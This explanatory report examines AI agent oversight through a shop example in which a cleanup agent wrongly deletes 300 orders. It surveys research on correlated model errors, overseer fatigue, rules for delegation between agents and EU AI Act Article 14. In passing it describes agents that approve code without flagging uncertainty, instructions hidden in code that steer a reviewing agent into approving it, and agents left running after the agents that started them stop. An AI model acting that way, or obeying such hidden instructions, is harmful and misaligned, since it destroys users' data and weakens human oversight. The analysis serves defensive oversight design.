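Ray's supervisor reduces random noise by checking more. Some errors seem to be random. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the same model shared only 52.2 per cent of their findings, so a second review can find something new. But if Cleanup and its supervisor both treat every order without a delivery address as a test, more checking by the same supervisor may just confirm the mistake.

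*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they were individually accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities rose. If the shop follows Ray's advice to pair the best with the best, its supervisor could therefore be especially likely to miss what its workers miss.

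Suppose the workers make 100 serious mistakes. A strong supervisor shares 30 of them and catches 90 per cent of the other 70, or 63. A weaker supervisor that is less similar to the workers shares only five and catches 75 per cent of the other 95, or about 71, so it is the better choice here.

Buying the supervisor from another company may not make it independent enough of the agents it supervises. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Averaging three forecasts with equally variable errors and that correlation reduces the error variance by about 15 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if the errors are independent. We can't infer from these forecasts how often newer models miss the same software faults. Surprising events can also make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

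There is little evidence on pairing one agent that writes with another that reviews. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes agents that repeated their original errors when they reviewed their own work, but notes that none of the papers it cites directly tested a simple writer-reviewer pair. For now, the shop's best protection is a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. A database query for open refunds would find the 300 orders even if every model misclassified them as tests.

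### Does oversight wear people out?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more than people can follow, so people stop paying attention to what they approve. As people do less of the work, they also lose the skills to judge it. If developers train agents on these careless approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that people approve without much thought.

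The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment fits the first part of this argument, but it doesn't show that people lose skills over months or years. Mitchell and colleagues draw much of their evidence on skills from other kinds of automation and AI use, such as essay writing, so their claim about long-term supervision of agents is plausible but needs direct tests.

They propose six groups of remedies. The examples here are from the shop.

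| Remedy | What the shop might do |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Ask the developer how she would recognise a test order before showing her Cleanup's list |
| Better-designed decisions | Present related changes together, and let software check whatever needs no judgement |
| Monitoring of oversight | Plant a harmless mistake occasionally and see whether she catches it |
| Training and exercises | Have her do some database work without an agent |
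| Workload and scheduling | Enforce breaks and rotate the job |
| Role design | Give decisions about deletions to someone who has no output target |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring a reviewer is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge her performance. The remedies also take time away from the work the agents were supposed to speed up.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user must authorise. The second is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation and that the explanation may be wrong. The third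 is that well-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that people with different needs can disagree about what an agent should do.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for letting coding agents replace human inspection. It concedes that a human reviewer who is unsure will usually say so, while a model may approve the code without flagging its uncertainty. An attacker could also hide instructions in the code that cause the reviewing agent to approve it. The paper recommends training reviewing agents to report when they are unsure.

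The case for less human review is convincing for routine steps, where reviewers catch few problems and use up attention they need elsewhere. It is much weaker for decisions like Cleanup's deletion. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Which older rules carry over?

First call applies best to AI agents when they share something that has only one copy, like a B-29 turret, which two gunners couldn't aim at different fighters. Coding agents can each edit their own copy of a program, so the shop doesn't need first call until it merges their changes. It also needs first call when an agent is about to alter the live database. If the refund agent had first call on all orders with open refunds, Cleanup would have to wait for it to release them, which would save the 300 orders even if nobody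 had noticed Cleanup's mistake.

A safe default also applies to AI agents, but stopping isn't always safe. If the developer leaves her desk, Cleanup can wait an hour to delete old orders. An agent halfway through changing the live database may need to finish or undo the change first, because stopping there could prevent customers from ordering. Foster points out that agents may start other agents that keep running after the first ones stop. A switch like the nose gunner's would have to withdraw permissions from those agents too.

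Announced handovers are useful when one person takes over from another. The outgoing developer can list open requests and temporary permissions, and her colleague can confirm that he has them. Announcements between agents are riskier because an agent reads instructions and ordinary data in much the same way. Cleanup might mistake a customer's note saying "these orders are ready to delete" for a release from the refund agent. The shop should record the handover in a setting that the database checks and that customers' messages can't change.

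Foster lists what delegation between agents should preserve, including authority, budgets, deadlines, accountability and the right to revoke permission. How to preserve all of them remains an open problem. The paper is a research proposal, so it doesn't show that preserving them helps a person perform better with ten agents.

The older cases apply only in part to AI agents. A gunner could often see where his bullets went, but the deleted orders might go unnoticed until a customer complained. The B-29's designers also knew the few things a turret could do. A coding agent can combine its tools in ways nobody listed, so permission to "clean up the database" covers many more possible actions than control of a turret did.

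One agent can also make another agent's action unsafe. Suppose a developer permits a cleanup agent to delete a list of orders that have no open refunds, but a refund agent opens refunds on some of those orders before the deletion starts. The list is now wrong. The database should check the orders again at the moment of deletion, or the permission should expire when the orders change.

### What Article 14 requires

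Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems while they are in use. These include some systems used in hiring, education and credit, and some safety components of regulated products such as lifts. An agent that ranked job applicants would probably be high-risk, but coding agents aren't high-risk just because they write software.

Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can watch for anomalies and interpret the output. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong), intervene, and override, reverse or disregard what the system does. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, but for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it generally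 requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind barely cover whether people can realistically follow them. A screen with "approve" and "reject" buttons gives an overseer the power to intervene. But Anthropic's experiment suggests that if it shows her 300 requests an hour, she will rarely use that power when it matters, and a company would struggle to call this effective oversight.
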